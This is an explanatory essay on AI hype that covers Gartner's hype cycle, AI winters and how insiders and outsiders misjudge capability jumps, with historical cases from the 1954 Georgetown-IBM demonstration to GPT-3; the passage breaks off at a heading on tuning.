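# AI hype as judged by insiders and outsiders, and why jumps in capability mislead

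## What hype, insiders, outsiders and capability jumps are

Hype means public claims and expectations that exceed what a technology can do at the time. Artificial intelligence (AI) has gone through waves of hype since the 1950s, often after a demonstration or product that looked far better than anything before it. People outside the field tend to assume that a sudden change in how good a system looks reflects an equal change in what it can do. People inside the field disagree about how large the step was. They have promised machines that did not arrive, and they have also dismissed real advances.

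Writers differ over whether hype needs a purpose. *How media hype affects our physics teaching* (2023), a case study on quantum computing, defines it as optimistic coverage designed to create excitement, usually among non-experts. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) goes further and treats hype as a strategy of exaggeration to win confidence and investment. A definition that leaves out motive is easier to apply, because a sincere researcher can overclaim as badly as a salesman, and readers of a press release cannot tell which of them wrote it. The physics study also places claims on a spectrum from uncertain predictions based on sound science, through conjecture, to the absurd. A claim can therefore be hype when someone makes it and still come true later.

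### Gartner's curve

Gartner, a firm that sells technology research to companies, introduced the best-known model of hype over time, the "hype cycle", in 1995. Linden and Fenn (2003) describe its five stages in *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles*. A *technology trigger*, such as a breakthrough, a public demonstration or just a press release, brings publicity while only laboratory prototypes exist. Coverage rises to a *peak of inflated expectations*, when many start-ups offer products that are expensive and hard to use. The faults of those products become visible, press coverage turns negative, and the technology enters a *trough of disillusionment*, although some vendors keep improving their products. On the *slope of enlightenment*, better products appear and firms learn what the technology is good for. The *plateau of productivity* begins when about 30% of the intended users have adopted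 the technology, up from a share that is often well below 5% at the start of the slope. Linden and Fenn estimate that most technologies take five to eight years to go through the cycle, and that slow ones take one or two decades.

Two curves lie under the drawing. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, describe a bell-shaped curve of expectations, which excitement and social contagion drive up and real-world limits pull down, and an S-shaped curve of maturity, which rises slowly while engineers understand little, then quickly, then levels off. If B(t) is the height of the bell at time t and S(t) the height of the S, the hype cycle is their sum:

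H(t) = B(t) + S(t)

The sum dips only while B falls faster than S rises. If S climbs early, there may be no trough. Linden and Fenn report that instant messaging and text messages matured so early that they skipped both peak and trough. If S never climbs, the sum falls and stays down. The sum can therefore take several shapes, and the famous curve is only one of them.

Expectation and maturity also have no common scale on which to add them. Gartner's analysts place each technology by consensus, judging mostly by hype on the left of the chart and giving more weight to maturity and adoption on the right. Steinert and Leifer (2010), in *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, followed 46 energy and utility technologies through Gartner's charts for 2003 to 2009 and checked three of them (tidal power, a form of coal gasification, and solar panels) against counts of news articles and search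 requests. They strongly criticised the method and urged Gartner to base it on a mathematical model.

The main objection to Gartner's hype cycle is that few technologies seem to travel the whole curve. In August 2024 The Economist's *Free exchange* column traced technologies over time, using Gartner's own placements and some further data, and found that perhaps a fifth went from innovation through excitement and despondency to wide adoption. It estimated that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never climbed out. The column extended a 2016 analysis by the investor Michael Mullany. His firm, Icon Ventures, published it as *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, which said the predictions had held up "not that well."

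On the other side, Truong (2025), in *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, cites a 2020 study of 151 technologies in which most passed through all five stages. But Truong does not say how that study identified the stages, and adds that few researchers have validated the model systematically. The Economist's figure is also rough, but it at least comes from the relevant test, which is to follow technologies forward and count the ones that vanished.

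Gartner's defenders can point out that Linden and Fenn listed exceptions from the start. "Ghost" technologies work but lack demand. Others go extinct when a competitor overtakes them, or are absorbed into larger products. "Phoenix" technologies cycle repeatedly through enthusiasm and disillusionment, and Linden and Fenn give AI as an example. With so many exceptions, it is hard to say what would count as evidence against the model. The phoenix label does fit AI's history, though. Belsunces Gonçalves suggests this is because promoters can rebrand a vague promise after it disappoints, which they can't do with a narrowly defined product. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen prefer to treat AI as a changing set of techniques whose individual cycles overlap.

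The curve is still useful as advice to buyers. Linden and Fenn advise companies not to adopt a technology because it is fashionable, or ignore it because it has fallen out of fashion. They find the chart most useful for explaining why a firm's own planners recommend something different from the newspapers, and they recommend other tools for ranking investments. The curve is less convincing as a guide to timing. Prospect's *escaping the tech hype cycle* reports that Gartner's 2024 chart had generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) entering the trough, two to five years from the plateau. According to the Russian trade site ServerNews, a later Gartner chart showed none of 30 generative-AI technologies on the plateau, yet Gartner estimated that applications such as coding assistants had already won over half of their target market. Under the 30% rule of 2003, those applications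 belong on the plateau. Either the rule has changed or the placements now reflect something besides adoption.

### AI winters

An AI winter is a period of reduced funding and interest in AI after the field has failed to meet expectations. The term dates from a 1984 panel at the annual meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, where veterans of the 1970s cutbacks warned that pessimism among researchers could spread to the press, then to funders, and finally end serious research. The usual dates for the two main winters are roughly 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000.

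Pitkäranta and Hyvönen include reduced progress in their definition of an AI winter, but their own results give a reason to leave it out. They scored 16 published illustrations of AI's history on a scale from −10 (coldest) to +10 (hottest). The illustrations showed 1995 to 2010 as a winter, yet research on the Semantic Web, a plan to make the web's contents readable by reasoning programs, boomed between 2000 and 2010. Similarly, the historian Thomas Haigh found that membership of the main American interest group for AI researchers grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, during what people remember as the depth of the first winter. A winter is a drop in money and attention, which is weak evidence about how fast the techniques were improving.

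### Four groups of observers

An insider builds or researches AI systems, and an outsider judges them without working on them. This distinction is too coarse for most purposes, because people in the same group see quite different things.

*Laboratory staff*, who work at the companies that train the largest models, have better evidence than anyone else because they see unreleased systems, failed training runs and the number of attempts behind a polished demonstration. Many also own shares in these companies, which can attract capital, customers and recruits more easily with a story of rapid progress. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that even talk of existential danger helps, since it lets investors and technologists present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty. That may be so, but a motive for making a claim does not make it false. Staff can also underrate progress, since someone who has watched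 a system improve week by week may find its launch unremarkable.

*Academic AI researchers* read the papers, test the released models and know which ideas are old. They rarely see the runs that failed, and often cannot afford to repeat the ones that worked. Excitement brings them grants and students, but a researcher whose own approach has just been outperformed has a reason to call the winning system a trick.

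*Experts in other fields*, such as doctors, translators or mathematicians, can tell whether an answer in their own subject is right, which AI researchers often cannot. They usually judge an AI system from the finished product and a few of their own questions, with little idea of how last year's system would have answered. They could gain a useful tool, or lose work and status to it.

*The public, including the press and investors*, mostly sees finished demonstrations, chosen examples and coverage of both. Investors may also get accounts and private demonstrations, but the company prepares those too. Journalists gain from striking stories, while investors' interests depend on timing. Linden and Fenn note that venture capitalists do best to invest before the peak of hype and may want to sell some of their start-ups at the peak, so the same investor can profit first from other people's doubt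 and then from their enthusiasm.

Membership overlaps, of course. A professor may consult for a laboratory, and a reporter may own shares.

### What changes when a system improves

A *capability jump* is a large rise in measured or apparent performance from one system to the next. Because "measured or apparent" is broad, it helps to separate four things that can change at different rates.

*Apparent quality* is how good a system looks to someone who sees a limited number of its outputs. More fluent prose raises it even if the facts are no more accurate. A *benchmark score* is the result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can rise because the model improved or because the testers improved the harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions during the test. *Reliability* is how consistently a system succeeds when someone repeats or varies the task. People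 can truthfully say that a system "can solve" a problem whether it succeeds in one try out of ten or nine. *Novelty of method* is how far the techniques differ from earlier ones. An old method can produce a large gain when given far more data and computing power, and a new one may at first score worse than the method it later replaces.

People often disagree about jumps because they are looking at different items on this list. A user impressed by fluent answers and a professor who recognises a ten-year-old technique may both be right. Businesses tend to learn how reliable a system is only after they have bought it. Gartner (2026) wrote in October that concern about generative AI had moved from the capability of models to the reliability of applications and the return on investment. It said 17% of organisations had deployed AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with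 some independence, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years. It also expected more than 40% of agent projects to be cancelled by the end of 2027. Gartner sells advice on this problem, so its forecast deserves some caution.

Steady progress can look like a jump. Suppose a company sells an assistant that fills in expense claims. Each claim takes 20 steps, and one wrong step spoils it. Every year a new version halves the error rate per step. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct claim is the success rate per step raised to the 20th power. A clerk needs 10 minutes to fill in a claim by hand and 6 minutes to check one from the assistant. If the assistant's claim is wrong, she must still do it by hand. With s as the share of correct claims, the average time per claim with the assistant is 6 + 10 × (1 − s) minutes, so it saves time only when s is above 60%.

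| Version | Steps right | Claims right | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 3% | 15.7 |
| 2 | 92% | 19% | 14.1 |
| 3 | 96% | 44% | 11.6 |
| 4 | 98% | 67% | 9.3 |
| 5 | 99% | 82% | 7.8 |

The first three versions aren't worth using in an office, but the fourth is. Yet accuracy per step rose by only two points that year, its smallest gain so far. The largest gain in correct claims had come a year earlier, when customers had no reason to notice. The engineers saw the error rate per step halve with each new version. A clerk who tried version 2 and gave up will keep underrating the assistant until someone persuades her to try again.

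Real offices have different costs, so their thresholds vary and adoption is smoother than this, unless something leads many people to try a system at once, as the release of ChatGPT did in 2022.

The underlying advance, meaning the change in what the system can do across tasks or in the methods behind it, was no larger in the fourth year than in the third. Researchers use the word *discontinuity* only for an advance larger than the earlier trend predicted, and they measure it in years of progress at the earlier rate. Version 4 was a capability jump for the clerk but not a discontinuity. If it had cut wrong steps from 4% to 1%, that would have been two years of progress in one.

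### Kinds of evidence

Telling these cases apart takes several kinds of evidence. Historical episodes, from a translation demonstration in 1954 onwards, show a whole boom and its aftermath, although people remember the dramatic ones best. Experiments in which participants see a few of a system's answers and predict the rest can isolate the inference people draw, but the conditions are artificial. Trend measurements can distinguish a discontinuity from the mere crossing of a threshold if the score keeps its meaning over time, so the tests themselves need inspection. Surveys and interviews record what each group believes and may reveal whether hype spreads between groups, but they cannot settle who is right. Dated forecasts can settle that once the date has passed. Studies of people at work come closest to measuring reliability, because somebody loses time when a task fails.

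## Demonstrations and booms from 1954 to the late 1980s

### The Georgetown-IBM translation demonstration

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an operator who knew no Russian typed Russian sentences into a computer, and a printer produced English translations almost at once. Léon Dostert, who had organised the interpreting at the Nuremberg trials and now ran a language institute at Georgetown University, led the project with Cuthbert Hurd of IBM. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day. In *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, Hutchins (2004) thinks machine translation has probably never had more influential publicity.

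The program had a vocabulary of 250 items (word stems and endings) and six rules. One rule chose between two meanings of a stem. For example, the Russian words *ugla* ("of an angle") and *uglya* ("of coal") share the stem *ugl-*. The dictionary listed both English nouns under that stem, with a code number that made the machine inspect the next item. If that item was the ending *-a*, its code selected "angle". Another code on the ending then made the machine print "of" before the noun.

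The program produced good English largely because Paul Garvin, the Georgetown linguist who wrote the rules, gave it few chances to make mistakes. He picked sentences that six rules could handle, and he stored whole verb forms such as "is determined" as single items so the program never had to conjugate. No word had more than two English equivalents, and Garvin chose the ones that sounded natural in his own sentences. The sample contained no questions, negatives or compound sentences. Most of its 60 or so sentences came from organic chemistry ("They obtain dynamite from nitroglycerine"). About 20 covered other subjects, such as a sergeant's court martial, and journalists preferred to quote these. According to Hutchins, the chemistry rules would have worked with new nouns in the same sentence patterns, but Garvin had tailored the codes for the other sentences to the demonstration.

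The newspapers reported how small the experiment was, but also Dostert's forecast that in "five, perhaps three, years" machines might well be translating in important fields of several languages. He expected the number of rules to grow only modestly, to perhaps 100 for scientific and technical literature in general (Chemical & Engineering News, 1954). So the most consequential exaggeration came from an insider. Other insiders were scornful. Rival translation groups disliked research conducted through newspapers, and they suspected that the computer had simply retrieved whole sentences from memory, though the program did apply its rules.

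Soviet researchers read about the demonstration and had built a prototype by early 1956. That June, apparently in response, the National Science Foundation gave Georgetown a grant funded by the Central Intelligence Agency. The enlarged Georgetown team studied the 1954 coding scheme for a few months and then abandoned it.

In 1964 the American agencies that paid for this research asked a committee of scientists, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), to assess it. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) defined machine translation as turning source text into useful English without human editing, and found that nobody had achieved this for general scientific text. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group had still needed human editors to make its output useful, and the result cost more and took slightly longer than ordinary translation. In one test that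 ALPAC cited, readers of unedited machine translations in physics worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations and scored 29% lower on comprehension. One system, essentially Georgetown's, had translated the term for guinea pigs as "maritime piglets". The government had spent about $20 million on the research in ten years, more than it spent on human translation in a year.

ALPAC printed recent machine translations beside sentences from 1954 and observed that the old ones were easier to read. It called such early translations "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins objects that this compared full-scale systems with a demonstration built to attract funds. That would make it an unfair measure of progress, but the committee labelled the old sentences as simple or selected text and used them mainly to warn that small demonstrations mislead.

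The committee wanted continued funding for computational linguistics as a science, but readers of its report mostly paid attention to the verdict on translation. Nelson (1967) could name only a few American institutions that still had projects. CIO, a trade magazine, quotes Hutchins's later judgement that the report ended substantial American funding for about twenty years.

### Dreyfus and the first-step fallacy

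Dostert had planned to add words and rules until the program could translate anything. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticising AI research in the 1960s, thought such plans rested on a mistake he called the first-step fallacy. He took the idea from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had organised the first conference on machine translation in 1952. Dostert, at first a sceptic, had become an enthusiast at that conference.

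According to this argument, a researcher solves a simplified version of a problem and infers that more of the same work will solve the full version. That follows only if the remaining difficulties are like the ones already overcome. But the simplification may have removed a different kind of difficulty, in which case the first success is little guide to how far away the goal is. Dreyfus's brother Stuart compared such researchers to a monkey that climbs a tree and reports progress towards the moon.

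Bar-Hillel gave an example of what the simplification could remove. In "The box was in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure for a small child, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. A translator needs to know roughly how big these things are, which can't be learned from a rule about neighbouring words. Dostert was aware of ambiguity. According to one newspaper, he predicted that the machine would eventually choose the right sense of "apron" in a sentence about an aeroplane and housework. He seems to have thought that some of the next 94 rules would handle it. Ten years later Victor Yngve, a leading researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote that the field had hit a "semantic barrier" and would need machines that understood what they translated.

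The argument fits the Georgetown case well but is less useful for prediction, since successful technologies also have first steps. In 1954 the writer Neil Macdonald compared the demonstration to Kitty Hawk, where the Wright brothers first flew, and their aeroplane did lead to the airliner after many improvements. Someone who hears only that a first step succeeded can't tell whether the technology will go on to succeed. It would help to know how performance changes as the task gets wider, for instance when a stranger picks the sentences, but the 1954 demonstration offered no evidence on this.

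Dreyfus also held the stronger view that programs made of rules would never reach general intelligence, because people rely on bodily skills and a background of shared practices that nobody can write down as rules. One can reject this view and still accept the first-step argument, which is only that an early success is poor evidence of being close to the goal.

### The perceptron

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, wanted a machine that could learn to recognise things without rules written by a programmer. His perceptron was an early neural network, a system of simple connected units loosely modelled on nerve cells. A grid of light sensors sent signals through random connections to a layer of "association units", which sent signals of varying strength to a response unit. The response unit gave one of two answers, depending on the total of those signals.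 Training adjusted the signal strengths until the machine gave the right answers.

In July 1958 Rosenblatt and the Office of Naval Research, which funded him, presented the project to reporters in Washington. The physical machine did not exist yet, so they simulated it on an IBM computer. They showed it 100 squares, each on the left or right of its field of view, and it identified the correct side 97 times. The New York Times reported that the Navy expected the eventual machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and "be conscious of its existence". A second Times story was headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself", according to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*. The New Yorker called the perceptron the first serious rival to the human brain.

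Telling left from right was close to the easiest task the researchers could have set. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, explains that the perceptron grouped images by how many sensors they had in common. Two squares on the left activate many of the same sensors, while a square on the left and one on the right share none. If the researchers had put squares and triangles of similar size on both sides and asked for the shape, the perceptron would have failed. The score of 97 was accurate, but a reporter who took it as a sign that the machine could see was assuming an ability the test hadn't measured.

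Some of the exaggeration seems to have been Rosenblatt's own. He complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds", and one Oklahoma paper did announce a Frankenstein monster. But in his laboratory's magazine that summer, Rosenblatt (1958) introduced a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". He said an improved version could be expected to sort "any arbitrary environment" into meaningful classes with no human training, and he imagined it translating speech, writing abstracts for scientists and travelling on spacecraft as a robot passenger. In the same article, he warned readers not to expect practical applications in the immediate future and acknowledged that the next stage might take ten years.

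Olazaran thinks the usual story that Rosenblatt oversold his machine and brought the backlash on himself is too simple, because Rosenblatt's technical papers stated the machine's limits openly. The papers do seem to have done so, but the general public did not read them, and his funder had its own reasons for publicity. Marshall Yovits of the Office of Naval Research told Olazaran that a government body needs press releases to keep public support.

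Researchers' vocabulary probably made the hype worse. Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, points out that researchers use words such as "learn", "read" and "predict" in technical senses, while a general audience associates them with thinking and understanding. An engineer who said in 1958 that the perceptron had learned left from right meant that some connection strengths had changed, but the Times reported that it had learned "almost the way a child learns".

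Marvin Minsky, who had been at the same high school as Rosenblatt and was now at MIT, argued with him about perceptrons at conferences. Minsky favoured the rival approach, in which programs manipulate symbols by explicit rules. In the mid-1960s he and his colleague Seymour Papert set out to prove what perceptrons could not do, and they published the results in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

A hall light with a switch at each end illustrates the simplest of these limits. Starting with both switches down and the light off, the light is on when exactly one switch is up. Logicians call this relation exclusive-or, or XOR. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 for a switch that is up and 0 for one that is down. A single unit multiplies them by strengths w₁ and w₂, adds the results, and turns the light on if the total is greater than a threshold θ. To get every case right, it must satisfy four conditions:

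| x₁ | x₂ | Light | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | off | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | on | w₁ > θ |
| 0 | 1 | on | w₂ > θ |
| 1 | 1 | off | w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives w₁ + w₂ > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no amount of training can find strengths that work.

Two intermediate units solve the problem. One fires if at least one switch is up, and the other fires only if both are. The output unit turns the light on when the first fires and the second does not.

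Rosenblatt's machines had intermediate units, but training did not change the connections into them. Minsky and Papert therefore asked how many points of the image a single intermediate unit would have to be connected to. To decide whether the number of lit points is odd or even, a machine needs at least one unit connected to every point on the grid. XOR is the two-point version of this task. To decide whether a figure is all in one piece, it needs a unit whose number of connections grows without limit as the grid gets larger. These proofs applied to one class of machine. Minsky and Papert had no proof for networks with several trained layers, but they stated in the book their intuition that extending the research in that direction would be sterile.

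Many readers thought *Perceptrons* had finished off neural networks. Papert (1988) wrote that it had really shown "something much less". He also admitted that some hostility lay behind the work, and he and Minsky both said they had wanted to stop funds from going to research they thought was leading nowhere. Technical problems also contributed to the decline. Olazaran shows that by the mid-1960s two other leading groups were already in difficulty because they could not find a good way to train several layers, and both moved to other work.

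Dreyfus's argument fits Rosenblatt's work less well. Later networks are much larger and have many trained layers, but they still learn by adjusting connection strengths in response to examples. Rosenblatt had taken a real first step toward them, even though a necessary piece was missing and he couldn't say when anyone would find it. His critics inferred that the whole approach would fail because a simple version had failed, which proved no more reliable than predicting success from an early result.

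### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described the program ELIZA in 1966. Unlike the reporters in New York and Washington, ELIZA's users could type whatever they wanted. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum picked this role because such a therapist can seem to know nothing about the world without arousing suspicion.

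ELIZA searched the user's sentence for keywords on a ranked list, took the highest-ranking one, and looked up the patterns that went with it. If a user types "I am unhappy at my job", the program matches the pattern "I am" followed by anything, changes "my" to "your", and puts the remainder into a template to print "How long have you been unhappy at your job?" If the user answers "Since March", there may be no keyword to match, and the program falls back on a stock phrase such as "Please go on". "My manager ignores me" becomes "Why do you say your manager ignores you?" The exchange looks like a conversation, but the same template that handled the first sentence would turn "I am a teapot" into "How long have you been a teapot?"

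Weizenbaum made only modest claims for the program. He published its workings partly because he thought an explanation would make it seem less magical, but often it didn't. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him develop ELIZA for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Some psychiatrists, including Kenneth Colby at Stanford, who built a similar program, hoped such systems could one day provide therapy where therapists were scarce. These reactions troubled Weizenbaum so much that he became one of the harshest critics of AI within the field.

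People now call the tendency to read understanding into a computer's output the ELIZA effect. The secretary showed it even though she knew who had written the program, so being uninformed doesn't fully explain it. Choosing the inputs themselves did not protect users either. Unlike a translation, which can be wrong whatever the reader thinks, a question such as "Why do you say that?" can hardly be wrong, and users read their own meaning into it.

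ELIZA also fits the first-step argument. More keywords and templates made the conversation smoother without giving the program any facts about jobs or managers. Its maker did not commit the fallacy, but the observers who extrapolated from the program and expected therapy did.

### The Lighthill report

In the early 1970s the British Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician famous for his work on fluid dynamics, for an independent opinion on AI research. It published his report in 1973. Lighthill sorted the research into three categories. He approved of advanced automation, which solved practical problems in industry and science, and of computer models that helped people study the brain. The third category was supposed to connect the other two, largely by building robots, and he thought it had failed.

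Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that has ten options at each step must consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead, and ten billion to look ten steps ahead. Toy problems hide this growth because they are short and offer few choices. He argued that the programs that coped with harder problems did so because their programmers had put in detailed knowledge of the subject, with little help from any general method of reasoning. His objection is close to Dreyfus's, but it also explains why methods that work on toy problems fail on harder ones. According to Wilson, Lighthill concluded that "in no part of the field" had discoveries had the impact that researchers once promised.

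It isn't always clear who made those promises. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, but he denied saying it. Charles Rosen, whose group's robot featured in the article, told Olazaran that the piece contained a lot of rubbish but had brought the group plenty of attention.

The Council printed replies together with the report. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist, defended the middle category as basic research with a subject of its own. Donald Michie, who led robotics work at Edinburgh, disputed Lighthill's account of it. He and John McCarthy, the American who had given artificial intelligence its name, also debated Lighthill on television. McCarthy objected that the three categories left out the work he and his colleagues did, which was to study how to solve problems and reach goals, whether in brains or machines.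 He also said they had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. But he agreed that researchers in the field had a bad habit of making a computer do something new and then publishing the fact without explaining which mechanism had made it possible.

That concession matters because, without knowing which mechanism produced a success, nobody can say whether it will work on a larger problem.

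British support for AI shrank to a few universities and recovered only in the 1980s. American funders also made cuts in the 1970s. Lighthill's description of the results in 1973 was broadly fair, and McCarthy's reply doesn't really refute it. Lighthill's doubts about the middle category look worse in hindsight. In the 1980s, psychologists who wanted to model human thought did much to revive neural networks, which later became a main tool of practical automation. This is roughly the kind of link between studying minds and building useful machines that he had judged unpromising.

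### Expert systems

The researchers who built expert systems had concluded that a program should be given detailed knowledge of one narrow subject, a view Lighthill might have accepted. An expert system held that knowledge as if-then rules, which its builders usually obtained by interviewing specialists. A separate part of the program, the inference engine, compared the rules with the known facts, applied one that matched, added the result to the facts, and started again.

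A program that checks computer orders might include three rules for adding missing parts. One adds a controller if the order has a disk drive but no controller. Another adds a second cabinet if the first has no free slot for a controller. A third adds a cable to join the cabinets if there are two. When a customer orders one disk drive for a full machine, all three rules apply, and the program lists the parts the salesman forgot. It can also print the rules it used, so an engineer can check how it reached the result. But it will not detect that the second cabinet is too wide for the customer's door unless someone has written a rule for that.

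The best-known commercial success among expert systems was XCON, which John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built for the Digital Equipment Corporation. The company began using it in 1980 to configure orders for its VAX computers, and estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. The task suited a rule-based system because human experts already did it by rules they could state, and a missing cable was easy to detect. But every new product required new rules, and as the rules multiplied, it became harder to predict how changing one would affect the others.

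The success of XCON and a few similar systems helped start a boom. Large companies set up AI departments. Start-ups sold software for building expert systems, or costly computers designed to run Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Japan announced its Fifth Generation project to build computers for logical reasoning, and the United States responded in part with a large military programme whose promised results included a self-driving vehicle.

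Insiders gave the clearest warning. Roger Schank and Drew McDermott, both of Yale, spoke on the 1984 panel that gave AI winters their name. McDermott (not the McDermott who built XCON, who was also on the panel) feared that expectations had risen too high. He described a future in which the military programme disappoints, the start-ups fail, the Japanese project achieves little, and researchers hurriedly rename their work to avoid the label AI. Schank, who had founded an AI company himself, worried that companies were drawing students and professors away from unsolved scientific problems to build applications with existing methods.

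McDermott had been making related complaints since at least 1976, when he criticised colleagues for giving part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND" and then concluding that it understood. This is the ELIZA effect among people who wrote the code, and it suggests that some insiders believed their own exaggerations.

The market for Lisp machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less money. Many of the start-ups failed or left the business, military funders cut back, and the Fifth Generation project ended in 1992 well short of its original goals. The autonomous vehicle made some progress, but far less than its sponsors had wanted.

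Disappointment with the technology is only part of the explanation. The computer scientist James Hendler, as summarised by Wilson, names three causes. First, cuts in American government funding in the 1970s took five to ten years to be felt, because projects with approved budgets continued. Second, AI researchers "disowned" expert systems that worked in industry and turned to problems where they had made less progress. Third, cheap hardware disrupted the existing arrangements for research. If Hendler is right about the second cause, the field was underrated in one respect while it was overrated in others, because it had stopped taking credit for things that worked. Banks, insurers and factories continued to use rule-based programs, often under other names.

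The first-step argument depends on the goal. XCON was a fair guide to progress on other narrow jobs with clear rules and checkable answers, but a poor guide to progress towards a machine with common sense, because it worked so well partly by avoiding any need for common sense. Investors and officials who heard that computers now had expert knowledge could easily confuse the two goals.

### What later succeeded

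In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised back-propagation, a method that works backwards from a network's errors to adjust the connections in every layer. Other researchers had found versions of it earlier. Back-propagation provided what Rosenblatt's successors had lacked, but networks did not overtake most rival methods until the 2010s, when researchers had far more data and computing power. Networks of this kind now read print and handwriting, respond to speech, write abstracts and translate, all of which Rosenblatt had listed in 1958. Most of his list was right as a guess about what trainable networks might eventually do, but it was hype as a description of what his own machine was about to do.

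From the late 1980s, a group at IBM stopped writing grammar rules for machine translation. Instead, it used large collections of translated text, such as the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament, to estimate which English words and phrases tended to correspond to which French ones. Neural networks later replaced these statistical methods. Dostert's goal was achievable, but his forecast was wrong by decades, and adding more rules like those used in 1954 did not achieve it.

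The sceptics' record depends on what they denied. ALPAC wrote only that useful machine translation was not in prospect and that a sudden breakthrough was very unlikely, and it was right for the next two decades. Yngve was more accurate still. He told the committee that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible but that nobody could say when. The committee's claim that there was no pressing need for machine translation was weaker. It based this on a surplus of translators and on the amount of scientific text that American officials and researchers asked for, at a time when 1,000 words cost the government between $9 and $66. Demand at those prices was a poor guide to how much people would want to read once translation cost almost nothing.

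## GPT-3, ChatGPT and DeepSeek-R1

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Most of the recent ones use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. The releases of GPT-3 in 2020, ChatGPT in 2022 and DeepSeek-R1 in 2025 made the public think these models had improved suddenly. Many insiders saw smaller steps and could point to earlier systems that used much the same methods.

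### GPT-3

OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, made GPT-3 mostly by enlarging its predecessor, GPT-2. Brown, Mann and colleagues call this "relatively straightforward scaling up" in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They kept almost the same architecture but raised the number of parameters, the connection strengths that training adjusts, from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. The training text grew from 40 to 570 gigabytes, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a workshop about GPT-3.

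The larger model, GPT-3, could pick up a task from its prompt, the text a user types in. If the prompt lists a few English words with their French translations and ends with another English word, GPT-3 continues the pattern by supplying the French. Researchers call this few-shot learning. The network itself doesn't change, whereas researchers had usually retrained a model on thousands of examples of each task. GPT-2 could do little of this. On questions about a passage of text, GPT-2 had scored 55 out of 100, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85 with a few. On a set of factual questions, GPT-2 had answered 4% correctly and GPT-3 answered 30% with examples, but a much smaller model with special training answered 37%.

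Brown and colleagues had trained eight models of increasing size, and the models' error in predicting text fell along the same smooth curve that earlier, smaller models had followed. Scores on most tasks also rose fairly smoothly with size. OpenAI's researchers could therefore see gradual improvement across eight models, while most outsiders saw GPT-2 followed by GPT-3, which looked like a jump.

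Not every insider foresaw the result from the curve. Earlier in 2020, Bisk and colleagues had noted that doubling a model's size gained only 1.5 points on a test of guessing the last word of a passage, and argued that more hardware and data were not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous record on that test by 8 points without examples and by 18 with them.

The public reaction to GPT-3 was largely on Twitter in July 2020. Synced (2020), a trade site, reported on a list of "jaw-dropping" applications, including one that created recipes and another that wrote comedy sketches. OpenAI gave access by invitation, so most people saw only outputs that somebody had thought worth posting. Gary Marcus, a professor at New York University and a well-known critic of such language models, had asked for access repeatedly without receiving it.

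Max Woolf gave a rare estimate of the success rate, which the programmer Willison (2020) quotes on his blog. Woolf had used GPT-2 and GPT-3 to write comic tweets, and judged 5–10% of GPT-2's usable, compared with 30–40% of GPT-3's. Someone picking tweets by hand would have had to read 10 to 20 of GPT-2's to find a good one, but only about three of GPT-3's. Although that is a huge improvement for the person picking, Woolf pointed out that a model that fails 60–70% of the time is still useless to a company that wants to post tweets automatically.

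Several insiders tried to lower expectations of GPT-3. In *GPT-3 and A Typology of Hype*, Delip Rao recalls that he and many other researchers put "GPT-3" and "hype" in the same tweet for this purpose. Even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, tweeted that "the hype is way too much". He was about to sell access to the model, so the remark went against his immediate interest, although a company also benefits if its customers don't expect too much. In June 2023, Fortune (2023) quoted him as calling AI in general "wildly overhyped in the short term", which leaves room for very large claims about the long term.

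Academic language researchers were often more impressed than Altman's tweet suggested. Quanta Magazine (2025) interviewed 19 current and former members of the field. Christopher Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried GPT-3 on his recent students' dissertation topics and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. He called the experience a "career-existential crisis". Christopher Potts of Stanford tried to show his group that the model was a party trick by giving it logic questions he expected it to fail, and had to admit he was wrong. Yejin Choi, also now at Stanford, rated GPT-2's common-sense knowledge near zero and GPT-3's about two-thirds good. The researchers were recalling events from five years earlier, and hindsight may have made their reactions seem stronger. But unlike most people on Twitter, they chose their own questions and knew what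 earlier systems could do.

### How tuning turned a text predictor into an assistant

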